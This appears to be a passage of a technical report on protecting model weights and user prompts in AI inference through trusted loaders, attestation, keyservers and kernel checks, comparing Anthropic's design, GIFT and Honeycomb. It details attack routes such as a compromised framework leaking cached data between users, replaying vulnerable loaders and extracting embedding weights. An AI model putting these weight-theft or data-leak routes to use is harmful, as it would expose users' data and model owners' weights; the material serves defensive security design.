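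A compromised framework could also mislabel who owns the data. For example, it could label Bob's tokens as Alice's to make the loader return an answer about Bob's contract encrypted under Alice's key. The loader would then decrypt Bob's tokens with Alice's key and get random 64-bit numbers. If the model's vocabulary has 150,000 entries, the chance that such a number is a valid token is about one in 120 trillion. Shi and colleagues therefore describe the result as a failed decryption rather than a leak. This protects only data that arrives encrypted, so it doesn't prevent the attack in which the framework supplies the wrong cache blocks, which are already in plaintext on the accelerator.

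### Jobs that need the content

Tokenizing is the clearest case of a framework job that depends on a prompt's content. Anthropic leaves it to the API server, while GIFT moves it to the user's device, which is practical because tokenizing takes little computation. GIFT also marks the end of an answer with a special ciphertext, so the framework doesn't have to recognise the end by its token number.

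Reusing the cache for a repeated opening is harder because GIFT's random bits give the same opening a different ciphertext each time a device encrypts it, so vLLM's hashes no longer match. A device could resend the earlier ciphertext unchanged when it continues a conversation. That would allow reuse within one user's conversation, but the framework still couldn't detect that two users' prompts begin with the same words.

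One of GIFT's main limitations, according to Shi and colleagues, is its assumption that the framework never alters content. If a future framework had to alter content, its developers would need to move that operation into the loader, which would enlarge the TCB. The assumption holds for a range of current techniques. In the paper's tests, the two frameworks between them joined and split requests, divided models across several GPUs, and ran prefill and decode as separate stages. They also used speculative decoding, in which a method that uses less compute guesses several tokens ahead and the main model checks them.

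### Other places where plaintext exists

Anthropic writes that only the trusted loader can access decrypted data. This is true of the software inside the inference server, but plaintext also exists elsewhere in the service.

| Component | Anthropic's 2025 design | GIFT |
|---|---|---|
| User's device | Plaintext prompt and answer | Plaintext prompt and answer |
| API server or other front end | Plaintext prompt | Ciphertext |
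| Serving framework | Ciphertext | Ciphertext |
| Loader | Plaintext prompt, answer and weights | Plaintext prompt, answer and weights |
| Kernels on the accelerator | Plaintext prompt, answer and weights | Plaintext prompt, answer and weights |

The API server is the largest exception for users. It handles every prompt and runs most of the request logic, so it is probably a large program that changes often. An attacker who took it over could read prompts without compromising the loader. Removing this exception requires encrypting prompts from the user's device to the TEE. Pattern Labs and Anthropic describe one method, in which the device checks the loader's attestation and then encrypts the prompt with a public key in the attestation. Only the loader has the matching private key. The company would then have to run its other request processing on the user's device, inside a TEE, or without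 access to the text.

Kernels are an exception for weights as well as prompts. A matrix multiplication kernel reads the decrypted weights and the intermediate data of every user in the batch, so a faulty or malicious one could mix users' data or copy weights into a user's output. When the accelerator's own protection is absent or switched off, data travels from the CPU to the accelerator unencrypted, an arrangement the white paper calls "not airtight". The operating system and drivers in the loader's virtual machine can also read the loader's memory.

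Anthropic suggests that the loader might one day require a signature from a safety classifier, a program that checks requests for dangerous content, before it runs the model. The loader would stay simple because it would only have to verify the signature. But the classifier would need the plaintext of every prompt it checked, so running it on an ordinary server would weaken the confidentiality of prompts in the same way as the API server does.

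### The status of Anthropic's design

In June 2025 Anthropic called the design "just a sketch of our research". The company was already working on its own implementation but gave no date and reported no measurements.

Anthropic's later plans have concentrated on other projects. *Previous goals*, an archive of the company's earlier security and safety targets, lists candidate research projects from February 2026, including a study of whether the company could adopt confidential computing throughout the development of its models. By April it had chosen two other projects: a small prototype of its systems under extreme security, including isolated networks, and a way to prove that a particular set of weights had produced a given output.

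Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap* reported in October 2026 that the company had built a prototype that runs on its production service and checks which weights produced the outputs. While developing it, Anthropic began signing all its internal token traffic, which revealed one harmless fault. These measures concern integrity. A signature shows that nobody altered the tokens in transit, but anyone who intercepts unencrypted tokens can still read them. The checks would therefore complement a loader, which hides data but doesn't by itself prove that an answer came from the right model.

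The isolation project is closer to the loader's purpose, because it is also meant to keep intruders away from the weights. In May 2026 Anthropic doubted that isolated networks would be feasible within one to two years, but by October it planned to run inference systems in isolated environments "in the near future". An operator could use both protections, since isolation limits who can reach the whole serving stack and the loader is meant to protect plaintext even after an attacker has reached it.

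Anthropic also has other defences for its weights. Anthropic's *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025), published with the release of Claude Opus 4 and a month before the loader design, describes a stricter standard against theft and misuse. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) includes controls against weight theft among the protections for Claude Opus 4.6. A company can have such controls with or without a loader, so they don't show whether Anthropic uses one.

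None of the roadmap's published updates through October 2026 mentions the loader. This is only weak evidence that Anthropic hasn't deployed it, because the public version omits details that could help attackers understand the company's current protections. The June 2025 design is best read as a serious proposal that was being implemented at the time, not as a description of how Claude runs today.

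## How a keyserver checks that the right loader is running

The keyserver must tell the genuine loader from a modified copy before releasing a key, even if an attacker controls every program that carries the loader's messages. To do this, it relies on a record that the hardware keeps while the machine starts.

### Measured boot

A computer starts in stages. In a simple case, the firmware starts the operating-system kernel, which starts the loader. In measured boot, each stage hashes the next one before running it and reports the hash to a trusted platform module (TPM), a security chip with special registers. Software can't write a value of its choice into these registers. It can only have the TPM combine a new measurement with the value already there:

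new register value = hash(old register value, measurement of the next component)

Real hashes are too long to work through by hand, so this example replaces the hash with the last three digits of (7 × old value + measurement). The register starts at 0.

| Component | Measurement | Register afterwards | Measurement, altered kernel | Register afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Firmware | 412 | 412 | 412 | 412 |
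| Operating-system kernel | 385 | 269 | 907 | 791 |
| Loader | 268 | 151 | 268 | 805 |

The loader is the same in both cases, but the final value changes from 151 to 805 because an earlier component changed. An attacker could easily find an extra measurement that brings the register back to 151 with this toy formula, but doing so with a real hash function is computationally infeasible.

The firmware has to measure the kernel before the kernel runs, because an altered kernel could start a malicious loader and report the genuine loader's hash. The kernel can't erase a measurement the firmware has already made. Nothing measures the code that makes the first measurement, so that code has to be trusted.

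A TPM has several registers, which makes updates easier to manage. Suppose an operator accepts two versions of the firmware, three of the operating-system kernel and two of the loader. A single register covering all three would have 2 × 3 × 2 = 12 valid final values, but with one register per component, the operator has to list only 2 + 3 + 2 = 7.

Measured boot records only what started, so the registers keep their correct values if an attacker exploits a flaw in the running loader.

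### Releasing the key

Operators commonly use envelope encryption for large files such as weights. A data key encrypts the weights, and a second key, which stays in the keyserver, encrypts ("wraps") the data key. Even for a 200 GB model, the keyserver handles only a data key of perhaps 32 bytes. To replace the keyserver's key, the operator only has to wrap those 32 bytes again. But if someone has copied the data key, the operator has to encrypt the weights again under a new one.

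The reference design by Pattern Labs and Anthropic releases the data key in these steps:

1. The loader makes a temporary key pair and keeps the private key in its own memory.
2. The hardware signs an attestation that contains the measurements and the temporary public key.
3. The loader sends the attestation and the wrapped data key to the keyserver over an encrypted connection, which untrusted programs on the host relay.
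4. The keyserver checks the signature and compares the measurements with its policy, which lists the loaders and settings it accepts.
5. If they match, the keyserver unwraps the data key, encrypts it with the temporary public key and sends it back.
6. The loader recovers the data key with its private key and decrypts the weights.

The signed attestation has to include the loader's public key. Otherwise, an attacker on the host could forward a genuine attestation with their own public key, and the keyserver would encrypt the data key for the attacker. Replaying an old attestation is less useful, because only the old loader's private key can decrypt the reply. An attacker who had extracted that private key could still replay the attestation, so a careful keyserver also requires each attestation to include a fresh random number, called a nonce.

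These checks make the keyserver part of the TCB. If it verifies signatures incorrectly, an attacker can replace the loader with a malicious program and still receive the key.

A user's device can make similar checks before it sends a prompt. *OpenPcc* (2026) describes a research system that runs vLLM in a confidential virtual machine with an NVIDIA H100 GPU. An outside service, which Intel runs in the prototype, verifies evidence from the processor and the GPU, then signs a token that expires after five minutes. The user's software then checks the token's signature, the token's contents against a policy, and a hash that ties the machine's public key to the token.

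The policy has to cover every stage of the boot. In describing the prototype's checks, the paper names only one processor measurement, the hash of the virtual firmware. Software that checked only this hash would accept an altered operating-system kernel or a modified vLLM, because Intel's hardware normally records their measurements in other registers. The paper's security analysis assumes that all the measurements are compared, so the prototype may check more than the description suggests.

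Anthropic is also exploring an arrangement in which other parties validate the trusted code and run independent keyservers. For example, a hospital could release the key to its data only to loader versions that its own auditors had approved, even if Anthropic's keyserver accepted others.

### Where the keyserver runs

An attacker who can change the keyserver's policy doesn't need to defeat the attestation. Pattern Labs and Anthropic compare three places to put the keyserver, which differ mainly in who can change its policy.

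| Location | Who could defeat it | Main difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| The cloud provider's key service | The provider, or anyone who can edit the policy through the model owner's account | Little extra engineering, since some services already support attestation |
| A machine that belongs to the model owner | An insider or intruder who controls that machine | Building a secure keyserver that checks attestations correctly and is reachable over an outside network |
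| Inside the loader's TEE | Anyone who breaks the TEE or exploits a program inside it | Building the keyserver and keeping its key through a restart |

The cloud provider's key service is the most convenient choice, but one stolen account can defeat it. In the white paper's example, an attacker takes over the model owner's administrator account at Amazon Web Services (AWS). They find the encrypted weights in storage, identify the key that protects them, and edit the key's policy to give themselves permission to decrypt. This works even if the loader is flawless and every attestation is genuine. The provider could also bypass the policy, since it runs the service.

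If the keyserver runs on the model owner's own machine, the provider has no part in deciding whether to release the key. Someone still has to administer that machine, and an intruder with that person's rights could probably change the policy there too, so Pattern Labs and Anthropic's claim that this setup eliminates the risk of malicious policy edits seems too strong. Requiring a second person to approve policy changes would make such an attack harder. RAND (2024) requires at least two approvals for changes to sensitive code at the third of its five security levels and above, and an access policy deserves the same treatment.

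With the keyserver inside the TEE, the key never leaves protected memory and no administrator can read it. But some TEEs have no permanent storage, so a restart would erase the key. One workaround is to keep the key in the encrypted memory of a TEE that never shuts down, which complicates the engineering. Updates are also difficult. If an administrator can configure the keyserver to accept a new loader, a malicious policy edit is possible again. If the list of accepted loaders is part of the measured program, the old keyserver has to verify its replacement and transfer the key to it.

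NVIDIA's *Trust & Threat Model* divides roles more strictly than the cloud option does. The platform operator, which runs the physical machines, should have no access to model keys. The company that supplies the confidential-computing software should have no production keys unless it explicitly runs the key-release service.

Pattern Labs and Anthropic recommend logging every decryption, wherever the keyserver runs, so that the owner can trace illicit ones. For especially risky models, the owner could also keep the keyserver offline until a loader needs a key. This is practical for weights, which the loader decrypts at start-up, but would be inconvenient for a service that starts new machines every few minutes.

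### Linking a measurement to reviewed source

A matching measurement proves that a machine started a particular file, but not that the file is safe. Someone also has to review the source code and show that the file came from it.

Pattern Labs and Anthropic want the source code to be open to every party whose weights or data are at risk. The model owner and the service provider could share it privately, so that the owner could check for leaks of weights and the provider for leaks of its clients' data. If they published it, users could check it too.

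After the audit, whoever compiles the program could still add code that nobody reviewed. A reproducible build addresses this because anyone who repeats it from the same source gets the same bytes. One party publishes the program, the others build their own copies, and all of them compare the results. Compiling the code, creating the container image (the package of files the program needs) and packaging that image for the TEE all have to be reproducible, because even a single timestamp added in any step would change the hash.

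If a reproducible build isn't possible, the white paper suggests using analysis tools to compare the compiled program with its source, or relying on an outside organisation to build the program and vouch for it. Both are probably weaker than a reproducible build, since the comparison depends on an analyst's judgement and the vouching depends on the organisation's honesty.

Even matching builds can be malicious if everyone uses the same corrupted compiler, so the build tools need vetting, and so does the way engineers obtain them. The white paper cites a 2016 talk at the Black Hat security conference about TEE build tools that the vendor's website delivered over an unencrypted connection. Anyone with enough access to the network could have inserted malware into them.

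The loader's libraries also need review, because a flaw in one can expose plaintext as easily as a flaw in the loader's own code. Pattern Labs and Anthropic advise starting from an empty container image, adding only the libraries the loader needs, and auditing them.

A small loader makes this work easier, because a program with few dependencies is quicker to audit and has fewer sources of variation between builds. RAND doubts that popular machine-learning platforms would pass a strict review, because they have so many dependencies. vLLM, which imports 244 libraries, would presumably have the same difficulty.

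A loader that rarely changes also needs fewer new entries in the keyserver's policy. An operator that trusted its whole serving stack and released a new version every week would have to approve 52 new measurements a year, compared with four for a loader released quarterly. These schedules are illustrative, and the real advantage is smaller because security updates to the firmware and operating-system kernel under the loader also change measurements.

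Outsiders can rarely check the whole chain today. According to *OpenPcc*, Apple publishes the software images for its Private Cloud Compute service in a public log, but releases only part of the source code and build process. Outsiders can't inspect the source code or the programs for Google's Private AI Compute or Anthropic's 2025 research sketch.

*OpenPcc* promises builds that anyone can reproduce from public source, but its attested machine includes all of vLLM. A user could confirm which version was running but would have far too much code to audit.

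### How the check can fail

If an operator leaves debugging on, an attacker who controls the host can use it to read the loader's memory, even if the loader's code is the version the auditors approved. The attestation therefore has to report the debug setting, and the keyserver has to refuse any machine where debugging is on. Pattern Labs and Anthropic warn that if a loader in debug mode can decrypt the weights, an attacker can probably decrypt them outside the TEE. *OpenPcc*'s client checks the debug settings of both the processor and the GPU.

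Old versions of the loader are a danger even after the operator stops using them. Suppose engineers find a serious flaw in version 1 and install version 2 on every machine, but forget to remove version 1's measurement from the policy. An attacker who controls a host can start version 1 again. The program is unmodified, so the hardware signs a truthful attestation and the keyserver releases the data key. The attacker then exploits the flaw to take the key or the weights. Pattern Labs and Anthropic call this a "Bring Your Own Vulnerable Enclave" attack ("enclave" is another word for a TEE).

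Checking only for the company's signature wouldn't prevent this, because version 1 has a valid signature too. The keyserver needs either a list of exact measurements or a rule that rejects versions below a certain number.

Removing a measurement stops only future releases of the key. A version 1 loader that is already running still has the data key in memory, so the operator has to shut it down. If an attacker has copied both the data key and the encrypted weights, changing the policy can't undo the theft. Removing the measurement quickly also means that any machine still on version 1 can't get a key after its next restart.

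The same problem affects the hardware platform. *OpenPcc*'s client accepts a platform with the status "OutOfDate", which means the processor's firmware lacks current security updates. This probably keeps more machines available, but it could let an attacker choose one with a known flaw.

A compromised build server can defeat the check without any mistake in the policy. Reviewers approve clean source, and the server adds malicious code while compiling it. If the operator copies the resulting hash into the policy, the keyserver will accept the malicious loader as the approved version. An independent rebuild would reveal the tampering if someone compared the hashes before the new loader could receive keys. If an attacker instead changed the source through a developer's computer, every honest rebuild would contain the same malicious code, and only a reviewer who noticed the change could stop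 it.

### What RAND requires at the two highest levels

RAND's security levels are cumulative, so an organisation at Security Level 5 (SL5) also has to meet the requirements of SL4. These are the ones closest to the loader:

| Subject | SL4 | Added at SL5 |
|---|---|---|
| Attacks to withstand | Most standard operations by leading cyber-capable institutions | Most top-priority operations by the most capable nation-states |
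| Encryption key | Generated in the TEE and stored only there | No way to recover a lost key |
| Trusted code | Specified in advance, audited and signed; outputs only the model's response | Only inference and fine-tuning, with limits enforced in hardware |
| Weights | A protected installation, physically separate from other systems | For public services, storage only inside the TEE |
| Software supply | SLSA Level 3 for all software | Built in-house or from an extremely reliable source |
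| Independent layers of defence | Four | Eight |

SLSA is a framework for documenting how a program was built. RAND warns that it doesn't cover a program's dependencies or detect malicious source code, so the organisation has to check the whole dependency tree separately. At SL4, RAND also suggests waiting at least 24 hours before approving any proposed change to the code that other software uses to access the weights. Without the delay, an attacker who had taken over several employees' computers could approve a malicious change overnight, before colleagues noticed.

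SL4 requires the key to exist only inside the TEE. This rules out a cloud key service and the model owner's machine, so Pattern Labs and Anthropic conclude that SL4 effectively requires the third location. SL5 is even harder for their design to meet, because the design keeps encrypted weights in ordinary storage and RAND wants the weights of a public service to exist only inside a tamper-proof device that contains the TEE. RAND knew of no such device in 2024 and considered SL5 unachievable at the time.

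RAND based these requirements on published sources and interviews with 32 experts, not on tests of complete systems. The experts disagreed widely about SL4 and SL5. Some thought the measures for SL3 would stop every attacker, while others thought nothing would seriously hinder the most capable states. But they overwhelmingly agreed that confidential computing was an important next step for protecting weights.

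### Later work on these requirements

In 2024, RAND thought confidential computing on GPUs might not be ready for production. The technology has since become more widely available. RAND's later guide, *Confidential Computing, Secure Enclaves, and Attestation*, lists several off-the-shelf products for processors and cloud services, including AMD's SEV, Intel's TDX and Amazon's Nitro Enclaves. *OpenPcc* attested a processor and a GPU together while serving Llama-3 8B. This test used a small model on a single GPU, but it shows that the combined check works on commercially available hardware.

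The most detailed update comes from the SL5 Task Force, which is writing a technical standard for SL5. The Institute for Security and Technology's *The Security Level 5 Taskforce* reports over 50 participants, including decision-makers from AI companies, chip suppliers and national security leaders. The standard's *Security Architecture Overview* puts all systems with direct access to the weights in isolated areas, where only tested and signed code may run. Two people must authorise critical operations on the protected models, presumably including changes to a keyserver's policy.

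The standard also calls for accelerators that can attest to their own state and block the host computer from accessing them. Data would stay encrypted until it reached the accelerator, so a loader on the CPU would no longer handle plaintext. The keyserver would then have to check the accelerator's attestation. Anthropic expects a root of trust in the accelerator could make the trusted part of its design much smaller.

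Current GPUs fall short of RAND's SL4 condition that the TEE resist physical attacks. According to the *Security Architecture Overview*, commercial suppliers exclude such attacks from their threat models, and NVIDIA's Blackwell accelerators still depend on a TEE in the CPU for memory isolation and code verification. The standard urges AI companies to work with chip suppliers now, because new hardware security features take years to develop. Nevo's *A Sprint Toward Security Level 5* proposes a national programme to reach SL5.

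The proposed network supports training and a company's internal use of its models, but it has no outside connections. It therefore doesn't show how a public service could meet SL5, which RAND expected to require specialised devices that didn't exist in 2024.

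## Which programs and requests the loader accepts

The loader runs kernels that the serving framework chooses, and the design assumes an attacker may control the framework. Kernels work on plaintext in the accelerator's memory, so an attacker could write one that copies the weights into the buffer reserved for answers. The loader would then encrypt the buffer and send it out like any other answer. An attacker with an ordinary customer account would have the key to decrypt it.

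The loader has to control which kernels run and which memory each of them reads and writes, because encrypting everything outside the loader doesn't stop this attack alone.

### Signed kernels

In Anthropic's design, the virtual accelerator accepts only programs signed by the company's secure continuous integration server, a machine that automatically builds each new version of the software. According to Anthropic, this ensures that several engineers have reviewed any code that runs. Such a scheme typically works like this:

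1. An engineer writes or changes a kernel, and other engineers review the source code.
2. The build server compiles the approved source and signs the result with a private key.
3. The framework sends the compiled kernel and its signature to the loader.
4. The loader checks the signature with the matching public key and refuses the kernel if the check fails.

The attacker's copying kernel has no valid signature, and changing even one byte of a genuine kernel makes its signature invalid. To get a malicious kernel accepted, the attacker would have to deceive the reviewers, steal the private key or take over the build server.

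The signature check works only if every program has to pass through the loader to reach the accelerator. Pattern Labs and Anthropic warn that a flaw in the accelerator's hardware, firmware or driver could let an attacker load a program by another route. That unchecked program could then read confidential memory.

Anthropic's assurance that frequent changes to the untrusted side cannot affect security doesn't cover signed kernels, because they are part of the TCB. Neither Anthropic nor the GIFT paper reports how often kernels change. If there were 500 changes a year, the illustrative rate used earlier, and each needed two reviewers, engineers would have to complete about four reviews every working day.

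These reviews can also be hard. In *Honeycomb*, Mai, Zhao and colleagues (2023) tested 149 kernels, the largest of which had 11,297 machine instructions. They note that neural network developers usually get kernels from optimised libraries or have PyTorch generate them, rather than writing them. If a program generates the kernels, reviewers have to examine either the kernels or that program, which then becomes trusted too.

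Old kernels pose the same problem as old versions of the loader, because their signatures remain valid after engineers find a flaw in them. The loader therefore needs a list of withdrawn kernels or a minimum version number.

### What a signature doesn't cover

A signature covers a kernel's code but not the arguments that the framework supplies at launch, such as the addresses of the inputs and outputs and the sizes of the arrays. A kernel that copies memory is an ordinary part of a serving system, and reviewers would have no reason to reject it. If the framework gives it the address of the weights as the source and the answer buffer as the destination, it copies the weights into the answer buffer, just as the attacker's own kernel would have done.

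This is the confused deputy problem. Hardy's *The Confused Deputy* tells a "nearly true story" about a compiler at Tymshare, which sold time on shared computers. The compiler had permission to write in a system directory because it kept usage statistics there. Users could also name a file to receive debugging output. One user named the billing file, which was in the same directory, and the compiler overwrote it. The user didn't have permission to change that file, but the compiler did, and nothing in the request made it use the user's permissions instead of its own.

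The loader is in the same position as the compiler because it can access all the accelerator's memory and an untrusted caller tells it which addresses to use. In the attack on vLLM described earlier, where Bob received a greeting meant for Alice, Shi and colleagues used only harmless kernels and changed the cache addresses passed to those kernels. A loader that checked signatures would have accepted all of them.

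The larger each signed program is, the less freedom the framework has. If each program is a single operation, such as a matrix multiplication, the framework supplies new addresses many times per token. If one program contains a complete pass through the model, most addresses can be fixed inside it, and the framework supplies only a few, such as the location of each user's cache. Larger programs would therefore give an attacker fewer opportunities, but the cache addresses alone were enough for the attack on vLLM.

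Anthropic doesn't specify how large its signed programs are or how the virtual accelerator checks addresses. *OpenPcc* describes Anthropic's white paper as a high-level overview without an implementation that others could deploy. Shi and colleagues, by contrast, explain GIFT's checks in detail.

### Ownership records in GIFT

GIFT's 5,600-line loader runs in its own virtual machine and has exclusive control of the GPUs. The framework can reach the GPUs only through the loader's 32 interface calls. At start-up, the loader registers every kernel that the models need, and it rejects any other kernel later. It also loads the weights into GPU memory and labels that memory "parameter". Registration limits which programs can run, as signing does in Anthropic's design. GIFT also gives each kernel a rule that determines whose data it may combine.

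To apply these rules, the loader records who owns each part of the GPU's memory. Each byte of private data must have exactly one owner. When the framework requests data from the GPU, the loader looks up the owner and encrypts the data with that user's key. Bob can therefore read Alice's data only if a kernel mixes it into memory that the loader recorded as Bob's, which the rules are meant to prevent.

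The general technique is called information flow tracking. Traditional versions label every number and add instructions to the program that carry the labels through each calculation. An earlier system that did this on GPUs slowed applications by a factor of 2.5 to 5.7. GIFT needs far fewer labels because one user's data usually sits together, for example in one row of a matrix or one block of the KV cache, and a single label can cover the whole row or block.

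The loader does not let a kernel read memory that has no ownership record, and it deletes an array's records when the framework releases the array. This keeps a new user's request from reading data left over from earlier requests, such as the old cache blocks that vLLM retains.

### How developers draw up a rule

Kernels for language models are easier to analyse than most programs. They contain few branches, and their source code is often available. Developers can therefore work out in advance where each kernel's data can go, which takes three steps in GIFT:

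1. A developer reads the kernel and draws an information flow graph, which shows the pieces of input that can affect each piece of output.
2. The developer translates the kernel from CUDA into C++, partly with scripts, and uses a tool called KLEE to check that the translated kernel has no flows missing from the graph.
3. The developer turns the graph into a rule, a short routine that the loader runs on the CPU before each launch of that kernel.

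KLEE uses symbolic execution, which treats a program's inputs as unknowns and builds a formula for each result. At a branch such as "if x > 10", it follows both paths, whereas an ordinary test shows only what happens for particular values, such as x = 5. Suppose a kernel should compute each output row from the matching input row, but a bug makes it read the next row as well. The formula for the first output row would then contain numbers from the second input row. KLEE would report a flow that the graph doesn't allow, even if the bug affected the result only for unusual inputs.

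The finished rule makes five checks on the arguments of a launch:

1. Each address matches an array in the loader's records.
2. The arrays have the shapes that the kernel expects.
3. The arrays occupy separate memory, unless the kernel is designed to reuse the same memory.
4. Every array that should contain weights has the label "parameter".
5. All the user data that flows into a given piece of output has the same owner.

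If any check fails, the loader refuses the launch. Otherwise it records the new owner of each piece of output and launches the kernel.

### Two launches of the same kernel

One kernel that Shi and colleagues analyse adds a bias, a list of numbers that belongs to the model, to every row of an input matrix. Suppose a batch contains one row for Alice and one for Bob, each with three numbers (real rows have thousands). The GPU also holds a separate array from an earlier step of Alice's request.

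| Array | Numbers | Owner in the loader's records |
|---|---|---|
| Input, row 1 | 2, −1, 4 | Alice |
| Input, row 2 | 0, 3, −2 | Bob |
| Bias | 1, 1, −1 | Parameter |
| Earlier result | 5, 2, 6 | Alice |

In a legal launch, the framework supplies the addresses of the input matrix, the bias and an empty output matrix. All three arrays are in the loader's records, their shapes fit, and they don't overlap. The bias is labeled "parameter". The first output row depends on Alice's row and the bias, so Alice is its only user source. Bob is likewise the only user source of the second row. The loader records Alice and Bob as the owners of their respective output rows and launches the kernel. The results are 3, 0, 3 for Alice and 1, 4, −3 for Bob.

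Suppose an attacker controls the framework and works with Bob. The framework launches the same kernel but supplies the address of Alice's earlier result instead of the bias's address. If the kernel ran, Bob's output row would be 5, 5, 4. If the model's weights were also public, Bob could compute his own input row and subtract it from the output row, which would leave Alice's data (5, 2, 6).

The loader stops this launch at the fourth check. Alice's array is in the records, has the right length and doesn't overlap the others, so it passes the first three checks. But the rule requires the owner label "parameter", and the record has Alice's name instead. The loader can detect the attack from the owners without examining the numbers.

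The fifth check matters for kernels that combine two arrays of user data, such as a common one that adds two matrices row by row. If the framework reversed the rows of the second matrix, running the kernel would add Bob's data to Alice's row. The loader would find two different owners for the first output row and refuse the launch.

Checking whole rows also takes far fewer operations than tracking every number. Shi and colleagues illustrate this with a version of the bias kernel that also replaces negative results with zero. For B rows of H numbers, tracking every number would take 7 × B × H operations, while GIFT takes 2 × B + 1. For 64 rows of 4,096 numbers each, that is about 1.8 million operations compared with 129.

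### Cache blocks and overlapping work

The attack on vLLM used the attention kernel, which reads a user's earlier tokens from the KV cache. This kernel finds the user's blocks through a table that the framework supplies. If a compromised framework lists one of Alice's blocks in Bob's table, the loader detects that the block belongs to Alice and refuses the launch. The loader keeps its own copy of the table so that it can check this quickly.

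The same rule would stop two users from sharing cache blocks when their prompts begin with the same text, even if the framework could detect the match through the encryption.

The loader usually checks a launch while the GPU is still running earlier kernels, so its records describe memory as it will be when those kernels finish. This is safe as long as the loader checks launches in the same order as the GPU runs them. Before data leaves the GPU, the loader waits for the copy to finish so that the key it selects matches the data.

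Keeping the order is harder when a GPU has several queues of work. For example, the main queue might run attention over Alice's cache while a background queue overwrites the same memory with Bob's data. The loader would label the result as Alice's, even though it contained Bob's data. GIFT therefore records the kernels that last read and wrote each piece of memory. A kernel may read memory only after the last write from another queue has finished, and may overwrite it only after reads and writes from other queues have finished.

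These checks should stop Shi and colleagues' attack, as well as longer attacks that move data through several kernels before extracting it. However, the evidence for this is an argument from the design. Shi and colleagues describe running the attack against ordinary vLLM but don't describe a serious attempt to break GIFT itself. A mistake in the rules, or in the code that applies them, could still let data pass between users.

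### Honeycomb's checks on memory access

Honeycomb (Mai et al., OSDI 2023) lets several mutually untrusted applications share an AMD graphics card. It checks that each kernel can reach only the memory its application is allowed to use.

When an application loads a kernel, a program called the validator reads the kernel's machine instructions and works out a formula for every address that the kernel can access. One of the paper's examples fills an array with a value. It has 128 groups of 256 threads, and each thread writes one 4-byte number:

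address = start of array + 4 × (256 × group number + thread number)

The groups are numbered from 0 to 127 and the threads from 0 to 255. The kernel therefore writes only within the first 131,072 bytes from the start of the array, whatever value it writes. The validator can prove this before the kernel runs. At each launch, a small monitor only has to confirm that the arguments meet the conditions used in the proof, including that the array begins far enough before the end of the permitted region.

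An address can't be worked out in advance if it depends on run-time data, as when a kernel reads a position from one array and uses it to look up a value in another. Developers then have to add a check to the kernel. Mai and colleagues added no checks for BERT, an older language model, or for the image classifier ResNet18. They needed 44 for NanoGPT, a small program that trains language models, because some of its kernels sort data. vLLM's attention kernel would probably need checks too, since it finds cache blocks through a table.

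Language models ran almost as fast as before. BERT was about 2% slower, and NanoGPT was no slower. Validating all of NanoGPT's kernels took 162 milliseconds and happened only once, when the program loaded. Launching an empty kernel took about 25 microseconds instead of 13, which matters more for programs that launch many short kernels.

Mai and colleagues put Honeycomb's trusted code at 82,738 lines, compared with about 1.5 million for the relevant parts of Linux, including AMD's GPU driver, and about 397,000 for ROCm, AMD's software for programming its GPUs. They describe Honeycomb's trusted computing base as 18 times smaller than that of Linux-based systems, which matches the ratio for Linux without ROCm. With ROCm included, it is about 23 times smaller.

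| Trusted part of Honeycomb | Lines of code |
|---|---|
| Validator | 12,299 |
| Monitor in the application's virtual machine | 9,839 |
| Monitor and sandbox around the GPU | 9,376 |
| Rust's supporting code | 50,864 |

The validator alone is more than twice as long as GIFT's loader, but GIFT trusts NVIDIA's driver, while Honeycomb removes AMD's driver from the TCB by checking the commands that the driver sends to the card. While building these checks, Mai and colleagues found five security bugs in the driver, all of which its developers confirmed and fixed. The prototype is incomplete because difficulties in connecting the card kept them from switching on AMD's protection for confidential virtual machines on the one that contains the GPU.

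Honeycomb would not have stopped the attack on vLLM, because it separates applications from one another and vLLM is a single application that holds all its users' data. An attention kernel that reads Alice's cache to answer Bob accesses only vLLM's own memory, so the validator would accept it.

One advantage of Honeycomb over GIFT is that it analyses the machine instructions that actually run, so a faulty or malicious compiler can't introduce a forbidden memory access after the check. GIFT analyses a C++ translation of the source code and therefore has to trust both the translation and the compiler. Mai and colleagues also deliberately kept Honeycomb's validator simple by avoiding a theorem prover, which can prove more complicated properties but would have become part of the TCB. One such prover, Z3, has about 525,000 lines of code. A system could use both approaches, with a Honeycomb-style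 validator confirming what a compiled kernel can access and a GIFT rule determining whose data it may combine.

### What GIFT's rules leave open

Writing GIFT's rules is still partly manual. A developer draws the graph and helps translate the kernel, and no complete tool automates either job for CUDA. If the translation omits a data flow that the original kernel contains, KLEE cannot find it. Services can share the finished rules, so an error in one rule would affect every service that used it.

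The source code of some kernels is unavailable for technical or legal reasons. Shi and colleagues suggest inferring approximate rules for these kernels by running them on sample inputs and observing which outputs change. They acknowledge that this may be unsound, meaning that a rule could miss a real flow. Suppose a kernel leaks data only when one 32-bit input has a particular value. A million random tests would have about a 0.02% chance of trying that value. A kernel is unlikely to behave this way by accident, but a malicious supplier could write one that does. An operator that used closed-source kernels would therefore have to trust their supplier.

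The rules also don't protect the correctness of an answer. A compromised framework could skip some of the model's layers or run the kernels in the wrong order, and no ownership check would fail if all the data belonged to Alice. The framework could also delete tokens from her prompt, because GIFT encrypts each token separately and doesn't tie it to a position. If it deleted the third token, it wouldn't know whether it had removed "delete" from "Do not delete the records" or "not" from "Please do not reply". Alice might then receive a fluent answer to a different request without noticing. GIFT leaves such attacks out of scope.

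GIFT also does not claim to keep the weights secret. Its rules must let any user's data combine with the weights, because every answer depends on them, and this may let a customer steal some of them. One of the first steps in running a language model is to look up each token's list of numbers in a table that is part of the weights. A customer who controlled the framework could send a token, run only this step and request a copy of the result. The records would list the customer as the result's owner, so the loader would encrypt that part of the weights with the customer's own key. By repeating this for every token in the vocabulary, the customer could obtain the whole table.

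Whether this would work depends on which results the loader lets the framework copy out. A loader meant to protect weights could release only the output of the kernel that selects the next token. Protecting weights is one of the two main purposes of Anthropic's design, so it would need such a restriction more than GIFT does.

### Malformed input

An attacker can also target the loader's own code, which has to interpret requests from the framework, prompts from users, the weights file and replies from the keyserver. Pattern Labs and Anthropic warn that a bug in the code that reads such data could leak confidential memory or let an attacker run their own code inside the TEE. The attacker could then access everything the loader can, and neither signatures nor ownership rules would prevent it.

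Encryption gives only partial protection, because a malicious user can encrypt a malformed prompt with a valid key. Suppose the model's vocabulary has 150,000 entries and the user sends token number 10 billion. The model uses this number as a position in its embedding table. A kernel that didn't check the number would read memory far outside the table, possibly including another user's data. An ordinary framework can reject such a token on the CPU, but here the framework holds only ciphertext, so the loader has to check every token after decrypting it.

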